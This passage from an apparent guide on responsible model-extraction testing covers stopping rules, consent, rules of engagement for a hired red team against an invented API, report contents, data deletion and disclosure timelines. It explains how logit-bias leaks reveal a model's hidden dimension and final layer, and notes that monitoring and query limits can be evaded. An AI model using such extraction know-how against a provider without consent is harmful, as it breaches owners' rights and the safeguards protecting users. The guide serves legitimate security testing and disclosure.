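The tester should compare the ceiling with a forecast of the next measurement, because a measurement can show that the copy is too good only after the tester has made it. In the review-sorting test, agreement was 68% after 1,000 queries and 74.4% after 2,000. With a ceiling of 75%, a tester who looked only at the measurements would go on to 4,000 queries and reach 79.5%. A tester who noticed that each doubling removed a fifth of the disagreement would predict that result and stop at 2,000. The ceiling also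 has to be above 54%, because the student agreed with the target 54% of the time before any training.

The tester should also promise to use the copy only to measure it against the test questions, not to save on usage fees or to search for inputs that get past the original. This promise can also help protect the tester. Companies that adopt HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* give good-faith research a limited exemption from terms of service that would interfere with it. According to the statement, duplicating an AI system to create a competing product may not count as good faith, and testers should get in touch before doing anything doubtful.

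Before each new batch of queries, the tester should ask whether any likely result would change what the owner does. Suppose the estimate of $125 for the invented API's final layer could be wrong by a factor of four either way, so the true cost is between about $31 and $500. If the owner would fix any leak that costs less than $1,000 to exploit, a more precise estimate wouldn't change that decision, and the tester should stop. If the owner's threshold is $300, the tester has reason to find out whether the cost is above or below it, but a few well-chosen queries will usually do that better than extracting the layer. Testers rarely know the threshold, but they can ask when they request permission. If they get no answer, they should stop at the first result that a triager can reproduce.

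Some events should end the test even if the tester is within every limit. If an answer contains someone else's private data, the ordinary rule to stop testing and delete the data works well. The tester should also stop if the owner asks them to or blocks their account, since continuing could turn a breach of contract into a computer-crime case.

### The arguments against finishing

Security researchers have had a guide to such decisions since *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally, Dittrich and colleagues, 2012). The US Department of Homeland Security funded the work, which adapts the Belmont Report of 1979, an American guide to ethics in medical and behavioural research, to research on computer systems. It has four principles:

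- Respect for persons, which usually means getting people's informed consent.
- Beneficence, which means weighing the probable harms and benefits for everyone affected.
- Justice, which means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly.
- Respect for law and the public interest, which includes keeping to contracts and being open about methods.

Kenneally and Dittrich wrote for independent and corporate researchers as well as academics, though nothing obliges a bounty tester to follow them.

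One argument against finishing is that nobody can recall a copied model. A company can make a leaked password worthless by changing it, but extracted weights stay useful for as long as the company uses the model, even after it fixes the interface. The tester can delete the copy, but the company can't verify the deletion. Under the principle of beneficence, this harm counts heavily against making a complete copy of a current model. It counted for much less when Carlini and colleagues extracted one layer each from ada and babbage, which were already old.

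A copy of the weights also makes the tester's computer worth attacking. Kenneally and Dittrich point out that research records about identifiable people are a risk for as long as they exist, and they want researchers to protect such records throughout and destroy risky data when the work is over. The same reasoning applies to weights, which may be protected by a security team at an AI company but only by a laptop password on the tester's machine. Using an isolated machine and deleting the copy quickly reduce the risk a good deal, so the risk is mainly a reason to handle a copy carefully and keep it briefly.

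A copy also lacks the provider's safeguards, as Anthropic argues about distillation. How much this matters depends on what the copy can do. If a copy of a general-purpose model answers dangerous questions, people who had no part in the test bear the harm, while the tester gets the bounty or the publication. The principle of justice counts against this. But a copy of a model that only sorts reviews can't help anyone build a weapon, and a single layer of weights can't run, so this argument is weak for many limited extractions.

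The most decisive objection to finishing an extraction is that the owner hasn't consented. The principle of respect for persons isn't what makes it decisive, because that principle protects individuals, not companies. An AI company's interests count under beneficence, and Kenneally and Dittrich also ask researchers to find out which contracts apply to their work and respect them. A tester who has accepted terms that forbid extraction, and has no permission that overrides them, can't finish without going against this guidance.

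Extracting a model can also affect the people in its training data, if the model reveals something about them. Tramèr and colleagues used a copied face-recognition model to reconstruct the faces of 40 people. If a company had owned that model, its permission to extract it would not have counted as consent from those 40 people.

Kenneally and Dittrich also hold that consent to one research purpose doesn't cover another. They are writing about research subjects, but the same caution makes sense with owners. A tester who has permission to measure a hidden dimension still needs separate permission to extract the layer, even if the same queries would do both.

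### The arguments for finishing

Companies do turn down reports when testers stop before showing enough impact. Piao and colleagues found that eight AI companies excluded some AI flaws because they saw too little demonstrable impact. Five of the nine companies most open to AI reports made exceptions to their exclusions if a tester could demonstrate harm. A finished extraction would convince almost anyone of the harm.

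But a tester can demonstrate harm without taking everything. Green's report on encrypted reasoning, in which Anthropic saw no security implications, did not include a test with an invented secret. Such a test would have exposed nobody's data. A tester whose limited proof doesn't convince the company should therefore ask what the company doubts and test that. Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines* (2026), for example, allow a tester to request one review of a decision within 30 days, with a written explanation and any new information.

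Another argument for finishing is that estimates can be wrong. The forecast that 37,000 queries would produce a good review sorter fails completely if the student can never get below 12% disagreement. Finishing would show whether the forecast was right, but the owner can usually find out more safely by running the tester's code. For behaviour copying, the tester can continue the test on an open model. In a few cases only the tester can do the work, such as when a small company bought its model from a contractor and has nobody able to run the test.

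Attackers won't stop at a limited proof, which is a good reason to report quickly. It is a weaker reason for the tester to finish the extraction, because the owner already knows what an attacker could do next. The case for finishing is stronger if attackers already have the model, since another copy then adds less harm. Kenneally and Dittrich accept this kind of reasoning, because they want ethics boards to judge a study's risks against those that people already face when they use computers. But testers seldom know whether attackers have succeeded, and an owner that does know hardly needs the tester's copy as proof.

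Some programmes pay only for exact or complete extraction, so a tester who stops early may lose the reward. Kenneally and Dittrich would not count this loss, because they tell researchers to compare risks with the benefit to society, excluding any benefit to the researchers themselves. However, the tester would have a fair complaint about the programme's rules.

Finishing is therefore justified if the owner has explicitly agreed to it, the missing part could change the owner's decision, and there is no safer way to find it out. Without the owner's agreement, even the most sympathetic case is weak. Suppose anyone who extracts a hospital's model can reconstruct patients' records from it, and the hospital ignores every warning. Kenneally and Dittrich accept that a law can work against the public interest, but a researcher who breaks it needs an ethical justification and must be ready to accept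 the consequences. Finishing would show the patients' records to the tester. The tester could instead train a replica on invented patient records, extract that, and take the result to the hospital's regulator.

### How Google's exactness rule rewarded finishing

Suppose Google's 2023 rule, which accepted only exact extractions, had applied to the invented API. A tester who spent $5 measuring the hidden dimension and then stopped might have earned nothing. For another $120, the tester could have extracted the rest of the layer and hoped for up to $13,337. Google also required that testing not "compromise any data that is not your own". Google's weights are not the tester's own data, so it would be difficult to extract them without breaking this rule. Google probably meant its users' data, but it didn't specify that.

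Google had good reason to ask for exactness, because a triager can check an exact number against the real one in seconds, while a claim that a copy behaves similarly may take days to assess. But a result can be exact without being complete. The invented API's hidden dimension is exactly 2,000, and knowing it reveals almost nothing about the weights. A programme that accepted any exact, secret fact about a model's design would keep out vague claims without encouraging testers to finish the extraction.

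Requiring complete parameters encourages testers to finish an extraction, and some descriptions of Google's 2025 programme include the word "complete". SecurityWeek mentions only attacks that "exfiltrate model parameters", so the requirement may be looser than those descriptions suggest.

A programme could also pay for a verified estimate. The tester would submit one exact measurement and a forecast of what the full extraction would cost, and the owner would check both. Microsoft's bounty terms of 20 November 2026 are a limited precedent, covering flaws in general. A tester who reports a flaw without a working exploit may receive a partial bounty, and Microsoft may add to it if the exploit follows within 90 days.

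For extraction, the additional payment would again give the tester a reason to finish. If a full report were worth $5,000 and the first payment were half, the tester would have 90 days to earn another $2,500 by finishing. It would be better to release the second half when the owner's test confirms the forecast. Tying the payment to the confirmed figure would also remove the temptation to exaggerate.

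That repair depends on the owner finishing the test, as GitHub does for personal data under its *Rules of Engagement*. Testers who suspect that a service exposes such data may query only their own information and must report the flaw immediately. GitHub's security team then assesses the extent of the exposure. An AI company could likewise run a tester's extraction code itself, which would avoid fees for 25 million queries and keep the copied model off outside computers.

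The drawback is that the company would be measuring a loss it has to pay for, so it would have a reason to find a small one. The two sides could reduce this problem by agreeing beforehand what the company will report, such as the number of queries and the average error per weight. The tester gives up little, because companies already set bounties at their own discretion.

### A case for stopping and a case for asking

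Suppose a bank lets shops check payments with a fraud detector, a logistic regression with 40 inputs that returns a precise probability. The bank has given a tester written permission to calculate up to ten weights. The tester uses eleven queries to calculate the bias and ten weights, then writes down predictions for five new payments that use only those ten inputs. When the tester sends these payments to the detector, all five predictions are correct.

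The tester should stop at ten weights, even though the other 30 would take only 30 more queries and a few seconds. The bank can check the ten against the real ones, and seeing the rest wouldn't change how it responds. A complete copy would help anyone who stole it work out which fraudulent payments the detector would miss. If the bank objects that ten weights aren't a model, the tester can hand over the script and let the bank run the last 30 queries.

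It sometimes makes sense to ask for more queries. Suppose a tester has used the agreed 1.1 million queries on the invented API and measured the hidden dimension. The triager accepts the measurement but doubts that the final layer would cost only $125 to extract, because a colleague thinks the server adds noise to the logprobs of rare tokens. Nobody at the company is sure. If the colleague is right, the owner will close the report, and if not, it will change the interface this week. More queries would therefore affect the decision, but the tester doesn't have permission to send them.

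The tester should stop and request an extension to read the logits of 200 rare tokens on the same 2,100 prompts, which would take about 105,000 queries and cost 53 cents. For each token, the logits on 2,000 of the prompts are enough to predict those on the other 100, and any substantial noise would make the predictions fail. If there is no noise, the extension would reveal 400,000 more numbers, or about 0.4% of what extracting the whole layer would reveal.

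The tester should offer the script too, in case the owner prefers to run the check itself. If the owner refuses both or doesn't reply, the tester should leave the estimate in the report and state that the estimate assumes rare tokens behave like common ones.

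## Agreeing the limits of a contracted red-team test

A hired red team can settle the limits before the test starts, in a signed document called the rules of engagement, whereas a bounty tester who needs more queries has to write to the owner and may not get an answer. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and Lucassen, 2025) argues that AI red teams should adopt rules of engagement from conventional security testing, because formal rules make both sides accountable.

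*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for NIST, contains the best-known template for agreeing a test's limits. GSA's *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*, a template that US agencies use to hire testers, still lists it. But it was published eight years before the first research on extracting commercial models, so a team testing for extraction has to adapt the guide's advice.

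### How a hired test differs from a bounty

Unlike a bounty, which is open to anyone who accepts its rules, a contracted test has the owner's consent only for particular people doing a particular test. The template by Scarfone and colleagues has a space for every tester's name, and at least the team's leader and the owner's senior management sign it. For extraction, every tester should sign, since any of them could end up holding the owner's weights. The owner can also check the testers' backgrounds beforehand and make their firm liable for damage.

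The rules can authorise things the owner normally forbids, such as extraction itself. They can also let the team open several accounts, which a bounty tester can't safely do, to test whether the owner notices an attack spread across them.

A hired team can also talk to the owner's engineers, who can say whether the server adds a logit bias before it calculates the logprobs and can compare recovered weights with the real ones. But too much help spoils the test. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported report from the British think tank RUSI, distinguishes three levels of access. Black-box testers see only outputs, grey-box testers see some of the internals, and white-box testers see everything, including the weights, so they have nothing left to extract. If the same people will test from outside and inside,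 they should do the outside test first.

The rules in the contract should list the exact outputs, settings and documents the team will get, because naming a level of access isn't precise enough. Hurel and colleagues count logprobs as grey-box access, although some APIs return them to every customer. They also point out that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI promises evaluators "sufficient access" without defining it. *Adversarial Evaluation Needs Rules of Engagement* recommends stating whether testers may keep outputs or exceed the normal rate limits.

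### Live service or replica

An owner can copy its own service for the test, whereas an outsider who builds a replica has to guess at the settings. The team can then finish an extraction on the copy without slowing the service for customers. Microsoft advises in its guidance on AI security risks that a test environment should closely resemble the final one. The two usually differ somewhere, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers can miss flaws as a result.

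Even a perfect replica leaves out the account checks, the live monitoring and the staff who respond to alarms. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) criticises AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the system around it, and a test on a replica necessarily does the same.

The owner also has to decide which weights to put in the replica. If the replica has the real weights, a team that completes the extraction gets the same secret as it would by attacking the live service. A substitute model has the same architecture and dimensions but worthless weights, so the team can take all of them. But a substitute may be easier or harder to extract than the original. It might not reproduce a quirk like the unused dimensions in GPT-2 Small. To test behaviour copying, the substitute also has to be good at the task, or there is no behaviour worth copying.

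A replica with the same shape as the live model also reveals that model's hidden dimension. If the team is going to measure the hidden dimension on the live service, it has to do so before it sees the replica.

Owners who rent their servers need to check the host's rules. Microsoft applies the same testing rules to a system's owner and to the testers the owner hires. Since June 2017, it hasn't required advance approval for tests on its Azure cloud, but customers may test only resources they own. Microsoft may also interrupt an attack in progress, even if it is part of a valid test. The owner would then learn more about Microsoft's monitoring than about its own.

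### Whether to tell the defenders

In a covert test, senior management has approved the attack but the technical staff don't know about it. This gives a better picture of everyday security because, as Scarfone and colleagues note, administrators who expect a test sometimes tighten their settings and loosen them again afterwards. Before an extraction test, for example, they might switch off logprobs for a week.

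Covert tests cost more than open ones because the team has to work slowly to avoid notice. They are also riskier, since staff may mistake the test for a crime and call the police. One trusted person should therefore know which accounts belong to the team and check each alarm against that list. An open test is enough if the owner only wants to know whether the interface leaks.

Catching the team once doesn't prove that the monitoring works. NIST warns in its 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning that motivated, well-resourced attackers can get around both query limits and detection of suspicious queries.

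### Who holds the data and who can stop the test

If the team keeps the recovered data, the owner can't secretly alter the evidence, but confidential data is then held outside the owner's organization, where it could leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent, as Hurel and colleagues recount. If the owner keeps the data, the team has to trust the owner not to change it. A good compromise is for the owner to keep the files while the team keeps a fingerprint of each one, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the file.

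Scarfone and colleagues want the rules to specify when testing must stop and how it can resume. A test that any member of the monitoring staff can end may stop at the first alarm, before the owner learns how well the response works. If only an executive can end it, stopping it can take too long. At 10,000 queries a minute, an hour spent looking for the executive allows 600,000 more queries.

Numerical limits prevent some of these arguments. The security firm Praetorian, for instance, limits itself to one password guess per account per hour in its *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*. In an extraction test, the owner can set the server to disable the team's accounts when the query budget runs out.

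### What counts as success

According to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), instructions for human red-teamers typically state a goal and can also say what not to do. For an extraction test, the goal should describe the evidence the team must produce. Scarfone and colleagues mention covert tests that stop just before the step that would cause a certain kind of damage, which demonstrates the risk without doing the damage. An extraction team can likewise stop once it has shown that more queries would reveal the weights.

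The rules should also cover what happens if the attack fails. A team that gets paid only for finding a leak has a reason to exaggerate a weak result, and a careful test that finds no leak is also useful to the owner.

### Sample rules for an invented company

Suppose a company called Alder owns the text-generation API from the earlier examples, whose model has a secret hidden dimension of 2,000 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Alder trained the model itself and runs it on its own servers. It hires two testers from a firm called Brook to find out whether the final layer leaks and whether Alder's staff would notice. The testers have already tried their code on an open model.

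| Item | Agreed terms |
| --- | --- |
| People | For Brook: Ines Hall (leader) and Tom Reyes. For Alder: Priya Nair (head of security), Leo Park (model engineer) and Ana Voss (duty manager). All five sign. |
| Permission | For these tests only, these rules override the ban on extraction in Alder's account terms. |
| Stage 1: live service | 1–5 February 2027. Up to five accounts, sending at most 1,000 queries a minute between them. The budget is 2 million queries and 8 million logits. The team adds tokens in small batches and stops within 100 tokens of the point where the count of large singular values stops rising. |
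| Stage 2: replica | 8–12 February. Same software, settings and dimensions, with weights that Alder has trained for one day on public text. The budget is 30 million queries, and the team may extract the whole final layer. |
| Off limits | The rest of the real final layer, customers' data and accounts, tricks played on staff, and any attack other than queries. |
| Who knows | Only Alder's three signatories know about stage 1 until it ends. Voss checks alarms against the list of test accounts. Other staff may block those accounts as usual. |
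| Storage | All answers and results stay on one encrypted machine at Alder's office, which has its own internet connection. Brook keeps only a log of its queries and the file fingerprints. |
| Halting | Any signatory can halt the test by phone, and the team stops within five minutes. Only Nair can restart it, in writing. |
| Escalation | If the team sees customer data or signs of a real attacker, it stops and calls Voss within 15 minutes. If she doesn't answer within another 15, it calls Nair. |
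| Success | Stage 1: the exact hidden dimension, and correct predictions of 50 unread logits to within 0.1. Stage 2: the substitute's final layer, with an average error of at most 0.001 per weight after Park finds the best-fitting transformation. Park checks both results. |
| Fee | $60,000, whatever the result. |
| Ending | All test accounts stop working at 18:00 on the last day of each stage. The report is due on 19 February. Nair overwrites the machine's drive by 5 March with Hall present, and both sign a record. |

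Stage 1 should take about 1.1 million queries, or 18 hours at the agreed speed. Alder allows 2 million because a tighter limit would have given the team a clue to the real dimension. The rule about singular values keeps the team from using the extra queries to recover more weights.

Stage 2 should take about 26 million queries. It measures the cost of extracting a full layer and the accuracy of the result, while keeping almost all of the real layer secret. The switch-off at the end of each stage prevents what Hurel and colleagues call access persistence, where outsiders can still get in after their authorised period ends.

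The live stage is too short to show whether Alder would notice a run of 26 million queries. Alder can partly test this by feeding the query log from stage 2 into its monitoring software. This would show whether the software raises an alarm, but not how quickly staff would react.

### When the model belongs to a supplier

Suppose an insurer hires Brook to extract the model behind its claims assistant, and the insurer's head of security signs rules much like Alder's. The insurer rents the model from a supplier whose terms forbid extraction. The signed rules allow Brook to test the insurer's own software, but the insurer can't consent on the supplier's behalf. If Brook sends queries through the insurer's account, the insurer breaks its agreement with the supplier and could lose the assistant.

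Scarfone and colleagues say that if some of the systems to be tested are on another organisation's network, that organisation usually has to consent to the plan in writing. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, tell reviewers to ask whether a product uses ready-made models from third parties. A red team should ask the same question before it quotes a price, and if the product does use such a model, get the supplier's signature.

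Some companies will say the model is theirs because they have trained a supplier's model further on their own data. The supplier still has to agree to the test, because the outputs come from the combined weights and the team can't extract the company's contribution without also extracting the supplier's.

If the supplier refuses, Brook can replace the rented model with an open one and test the parts that belong to the insurer, such as its account checks, rate limits and monitoring. This won't show whether the supplier's model leaks, and Brook should state that in the report.

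### When only a full copy counts

Suppose instead that Alder's rules had defined success as "a complete working copy of the model". NIST states that exact extraction is impossible. Logistic regression is an exception, but the statement holds for many neural networks and, in practice, for large language models. Brook would fail, the report would record that the model had withstood the attack, and Alder might keep an interface that lets an attacker extract a whole layer for $125.

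The same definition causes a different problem when the model is small. To succeed, Brook would have to take all 40 weights of the bank's fraud detector from the previous section, although ten would have proved the flaw. The bank would pay for a copy it didn't need and then have to make sure Brook deleted it.

Alder's actual rules avoid both problems by requiring a measurement and some predictions on the live service, and a complete layer only on the replica, where the weights are worthless.

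## Writing the report, deleting the data and publishing

Brook's testers can explain their results to Alder's engineer in person. An outside tester usually has to convince a stranger in writing, and that stranger may have many other reports to review. Google announced in November 2026 that it was seeing 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report had tripled in length. An extraction report should therefore be short and let the triager repeat the main measurement.

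### What the report has to contain

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, its version, the tester's location and how the tester reached the model, for example through the API or another company's product. For extraction flaws, the service the tester used matters as much as the model, but most forms only have a field for the model's name.

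Recipients also want to know whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. Only two of the organisations, Google and CERT, ask about this. CERT is a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports between researchers and companies. The tester should include this even if the form has no box for it.

A complete extraction report covers:

- the model, version and service, and the settings and outputs that leak when combined
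- what the tester ran, on which systems and when
- what the tester inferred, with the error and how they know it
- what a fuller extraction would cost, and on what assumptions
- what the tester deliberately left undone
- what data the tester holds, and where
- a proposed fix
- who else knows, and when the tester hopes to publish.

Suppose an outsider, not Brook, had found the leak in Alder's API, with written permission to send up to 1.2 million queries. The report could look like this:

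| Heading | Text |
| --- | --- |
| Summary | Your text API reveals the current model's hidden dimension for about $5.50. The same method would probably recover the final layer, up to an unknown transformation, for at most $125. It would not produce a working model. I would rate the first Medium and the second High. |
| Interface | Model Alder Text 3, version of 4 January 2027, through your public API, from Ireland. It accepts a logit bias from −100 to 100 and returns the top five logprobs to six decimal places. The server adds the bias before it calculates the logprobs. |
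| What I ran | I first tested the script on Pythia-1.4B on my own computer. It counted 2,047 dimensions and the true number is 2,048. On 8 January I sent your API 1,103,028 queries from my registered account. The script is attached and takes under two hours at your rate limit. |
| Result | I read the logits of 2,100 tokens on 2,100 prompts. The first 2,000 singular values are above 0.8 and the rest are below 0.002, so I put the hidden dimension at 2,000. For one new prompt I read 2,050 of the logits and predicted the other 50 before querying them. The largest error was 0.03. Both tests worked at the first attempt. |
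| Forecast | The final layer would take 25 million queries and 42 hours on one account. This assumes that rare tokens behave like common ones and that nobody blocks the account. |
| Not done | I did not query the other 47,900 tokens, use a second account, test your monitoring or try another model. |
| Data held | 4.4 million logit readings in one encrypted folder on one laptop, with no backup. They hold about 0.2% of what the whole layer would reveal. With your agreement, I will delete them on the day you confirm the result, or on 12 February if I have heard nothing. |
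| Suggested fix | Calculate the logprobs before adding the bias. This would raise the cost of the layer to about $1,850. Replacing the bias with a list of blocked tokens would stop this attack. |
| Other people | I have told nobody. Two other providers document the same settings, and I would like to warn them. I hope to publish the method, without your number, on 12 April. Does either plan cause you a problem? |
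| Question | Is 2,000 correct? A yes or no is enough. |

The attached script probably matters most. Anthropic may close theoretical reports from automated scanners or written by an AI, and Piao and colleagues found five companies that exclude AI flaws nobody can reproduce. Google has explained that reproduction is hard with language models because triagers who don't get the reported result can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the effect appears once in a hundred tries. A hidden dimension is easier to check than most model behaviour, because the triager can use different prompts and should still count 2,000 large singular values.

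Three of the companies that Piao and colleagues studied ask reporters to suggest a fix. The tester doesn't know which settings Alder's customers rely on, so it helps to suggest an easy partial fix as well as a complete one. The block-list comes from Carlini and colleagues, who say it would keep some legitimate uses of logit bias. They also considered limiting how many biased queries a customer can send about one prompt. But if the owner based the limit on the hidden dimension, anyone who found the limit would learn the dimension. The owner would also have to count queries across all accounts.

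### Getting a yes or no from the owner

Alder can check the number against its own records and tell the tester privately whether it is correct, as OpenAI did in the 2024 test. If it is, that confirms the leak, so the tester doesn't need to extract more.

If the answer is no, Alder shouldn't supply the right number or accept guess after guess, since there are few likely dimensions to try.

Some owners won't confirm any number. The triager can then choose a new prompt, and the tester can read the logits of 2,050 of the same 2,100 tokens and predict the other 50. This takes 526 queries and costs about a quarter of a cent. It reveals nothing new about the weights, because the tester already knows how those tokens' logits depend on each other.

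A tester may also want to prove later that they had the number first. They can publish a fingerprint of it, like the file fingerprints in Alder's rules, but only after attaching a long random string to the number. Otherwise anyone could fingerprint every plausible dimension and see which one matches.

### Recording the deletion

A tester who followed OpenAI's rule and deleted Alder's readings at once would have nothing to show a triager who had questions. It is better to ask in the report whether to keep the data until the owner has confirmed the finding. Carlini and colleagues deleted their data after working with OpenAI to confirm the results.

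The deletion record should list each file with its size and fingerprint, every place it was stored, how and when the tester deleted it, and who watched. People often forget backups, synced folders, saved output in notebooks and the logs of AI coding assistants. The record should also list what the tester is keeping. The tester can usually answer later questions with just the script and a list of the queries, without the model's responses.

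None of this proves the data is gone. A fingerprint identifies a file, but it can't show that no other copy exists, and a witness sees only the drive in front of them. The tester will also remember that the number was 2,000. OpenAI had only the researchers' word in 2024, and most owners will likewise have to rely on the tester's word. A detailed record is still better than "I deleted everything", because the owner can ask about each place on the list, and a false entry would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding if the data turned up later.

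How much the owner has to trust the tester depends on what the tester collected. Finlayson and colleagues show that old answers can stay useful to an attacker after a fix. Suppose someone had kept Alder's logits for all 50,000 tokens on 2,000 prompts. Every later answer from the same model is a weighted sum of those 2,000 lists, so an attacker who had them could work out a full answer from 2,000 new logits, a twenty-fifth of the number needed by an attacker who starts from nothing. The readings in the model report cover only 2,100 tokens, so they would not help an attacker work out the logits for the rest of the vocabulary.

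Saved logits can also hold information the tester never looked for. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict, better than chance, attributes the query hadn't asked about. The tester's prompts should therefore contain no private text.

### When to publish, and whom to tell first

Security testers have usually given a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made this practice popular and is now shortening the wait. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team has also dropped the extra 30 days it gave users to install a fix. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets even shorter deadlines. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated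 vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default.

These three policies cover flaws that the companies find in other people's software. The rules for outsiders who report to the companies are different.

| Who reports to whom | Time before publication |
| --- | --- |
| Project Zero to a vendor | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic to a vendor, from 1 January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 for others, or when a patch is out if that is sooner |
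| OpenAI to a vendor | Open-ended, but OpenAI may publish in the public interest |
| A tester to OpenAI's security bounty | Until OpenAI authorises it, which it aims to do within 90 days |
| A tester to Google's bounty | Reasonable notice, and time to fix the flaw if the tester wants a reward |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* makes the same distinction. A tester can't use Anthropic's 30-day deadline to hold Anthropic itself to 30 days.

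Project Zero's main argument for shorter deadlines is that language models make it more likely that several people will find the same flaw while it is still secret. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes a researcher who reported a flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh to do so in six weeks. This argument applies to extraction too, since two groups found the logit-bias leak independently. The team also argues that attackers can quickly turn a patch into an attack on people who haven't installed it. That argument applies less well to extraction, because Alder can change its server for all its customers at once.

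However, 30 days would have been too short for the logit-bias leak, which took the companies about 90 days to fix. Publishing after a month would have given everyone a cheap attack that still worked, although a shorter deadline might also have made the companies fix the leak faster. For a leak like Alder's, 90 days is a reasonable first proposal, because customers may need warning before a setting changes. The tester can suggest a shorter deadline if there are signs that other people have found the leak.

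Project Zero also announces each flaw report within about a week of making it (Willis, 2025). It names the vendor, the product and the dates, but gives no technical details. An extraction tester should be wary of copying this. An attacker would learn nearly everything from "Model extraction flaw in Alder's API", because the API has only a few settings to try.

Other providers with the same settings need to know about the flaw before publication. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, so the tester has to tell them. Their tool, also called FLARE-AI, can send one report to several developers and to coordinators such as CERT. The tester has to write a separate version for these recipients, with the general method and the results from the open model but without Alder's number. If the first owner has a confidentiality rule like OpenAI's, it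 may also have to agree to the sharing. Carlini and colleagues sent advance copies of their paper to every company that might be affected, even where they couldn't verify the attack.

### After a rejection

If a triager couldn't reproduce the result, or saw no harm in it, as Anthropic did with Green's report, the tester can try to answer. If the report was out of scope, another of the company's channels may accept it.

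A tester whose report is rejected isn't always free to publish it. OpenAI's confidentiality rule has no exception for rejected reports, so the tester should ask for a written release. Google is more relaxed. Its bounty team says "we buy bugs, not silence" and comments on drafts that reporters share in advance.

A tester can give notice of publication by writing, "I plan to publish on 12 April, so please tell me about any errors or risks." OpenAI withdraws its safe harbor from anyone who makes a threat, such as "Pay me or I'll publish."

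If nobody answers, the tester can take the report to CERT or another coordinator. When Anthropic reports a flaw, it aims to do this after 15 days without a reply. A coordinator may know whom to contact, and it can judge whether other companies have the same problem. But it can't release the tester from a promise of confidentiality to the owner.

### Why the flaw probably won't get a CVE number

A CVE number identifies a flaw in a public catalogue that security teams use worldwide. OpenAI can issue these numbers for its own products. Under the policy it published on 20 November (OpenAI, 2025), it will generally assign them to flaws in software it distributes but "generally not reserve a CVE ID for server-side issues". It also issues none for misconfigurations. A leak through a hosted model's API is a server-side issue, so Alder's leak would get no number under a policy like this.

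OpenAI gives no reason, but an obvious one is that a CVE number helps people find out whether they need to update their software, and a hosted model's customers have nothing to update. Other companies do much the same. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) cites Google's threat researchers, who note that cloud providers often fix flaws found by AI without requesting a number.

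As a result, other providers can't look up the flaw and check their own interfaces for it, and the catalogue is a poor guide to how common extraction flaws are.

The answer may be different if the leak comes from server software that many companies install. Google's researchers counted 212 flaws disclosed in such programs in 2026. If Alder had used the default settings of one of these programs, the tester should also report the leak to its developers. The developers could request a CVE number, which would alert everyone else who runs the program.

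If a leak affects only a hosted service, the tester can ask for credit. OpenAI offers to name people who report flaws in any advisory or release notes it publishes, but it may publish neither. The tester's own article may then be the only public record.

### Two decisions about GPT-3.5

In March 2024, two groups published findings on the same leak in OpenAI's API but made different choices about disclosing the model dimensions it revealed. Carlini and colleagues left out the two GPT-3.5 dimensions that OpenAI had confirmed, at the company's request. They published the dimensions of ada, babbage and babbage-002 because OpenAI had already deprecated those models and the researchers saw no harm in doing so.

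Finlayson and colleagues tested a different version of GPT-3.5 and published an estimate of about 4,096 for its dimension. They had collected nearly 6,000 outputs, and the singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They argued that the true dimension was lower because designers traditionally choose powers of two, and because corrupted outputs can only raise the measured dimension. For example, 504 corrupted outputs would make a dimension of 4,096 look like 4,600.

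They are right about the direction of the error, but their appeal to powers of two is weak. OpenAI's babbage-002 has a dimension of 1,536, and two of the LLaMA models have dimensions of 5,120 and 6,656, none of which is a power of two. Their evidence doesn't rule out 4,608, which is a multiple of 128, like most real dimensions, and lies inside the range they measured. They also guessed that the model used about 7 billion weights at a time, but that guess depends on the dimension being 4,096.

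Finlayson and colleagues don't say whether they told OpenAI before publishing or deleted the data they collected. They discuss OpenAI's response to the other group's work, so the cheapest attack had probably stopped working by the time they published.

"Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information" defends its method as useful to customers, who can use it to detect changes to a model. If the model's outputs change but still fit the old pattern, the company has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained part of the model. If the pattern itself changes, the company has probably retrained the whole model. An auditor could also use the method to catch a company that sells access to an open model in breach of its licence. These benefits are real, but they come from the method, which "Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" also published, and don't depend on publishing GPT-3.5's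 dimension.

Carlini and colleagues gave readers better evidence that the attack works, since the owner had confirmed their results. Finlayson and colleagues gave readers an estimate of GPT-3.5's size, though it may be wrong. The estimate was of little use to attackers because, as Finlayson and colleagues point out, knowing a model's dimension doesn't let a competitor rebuild the final layer or improve its own model. The method was much more useful to attackers, and Carlini and colleagues justified publishing it by arguing that others would find the flaw anyway. Finlayson and colleagues' paper supports that argument.

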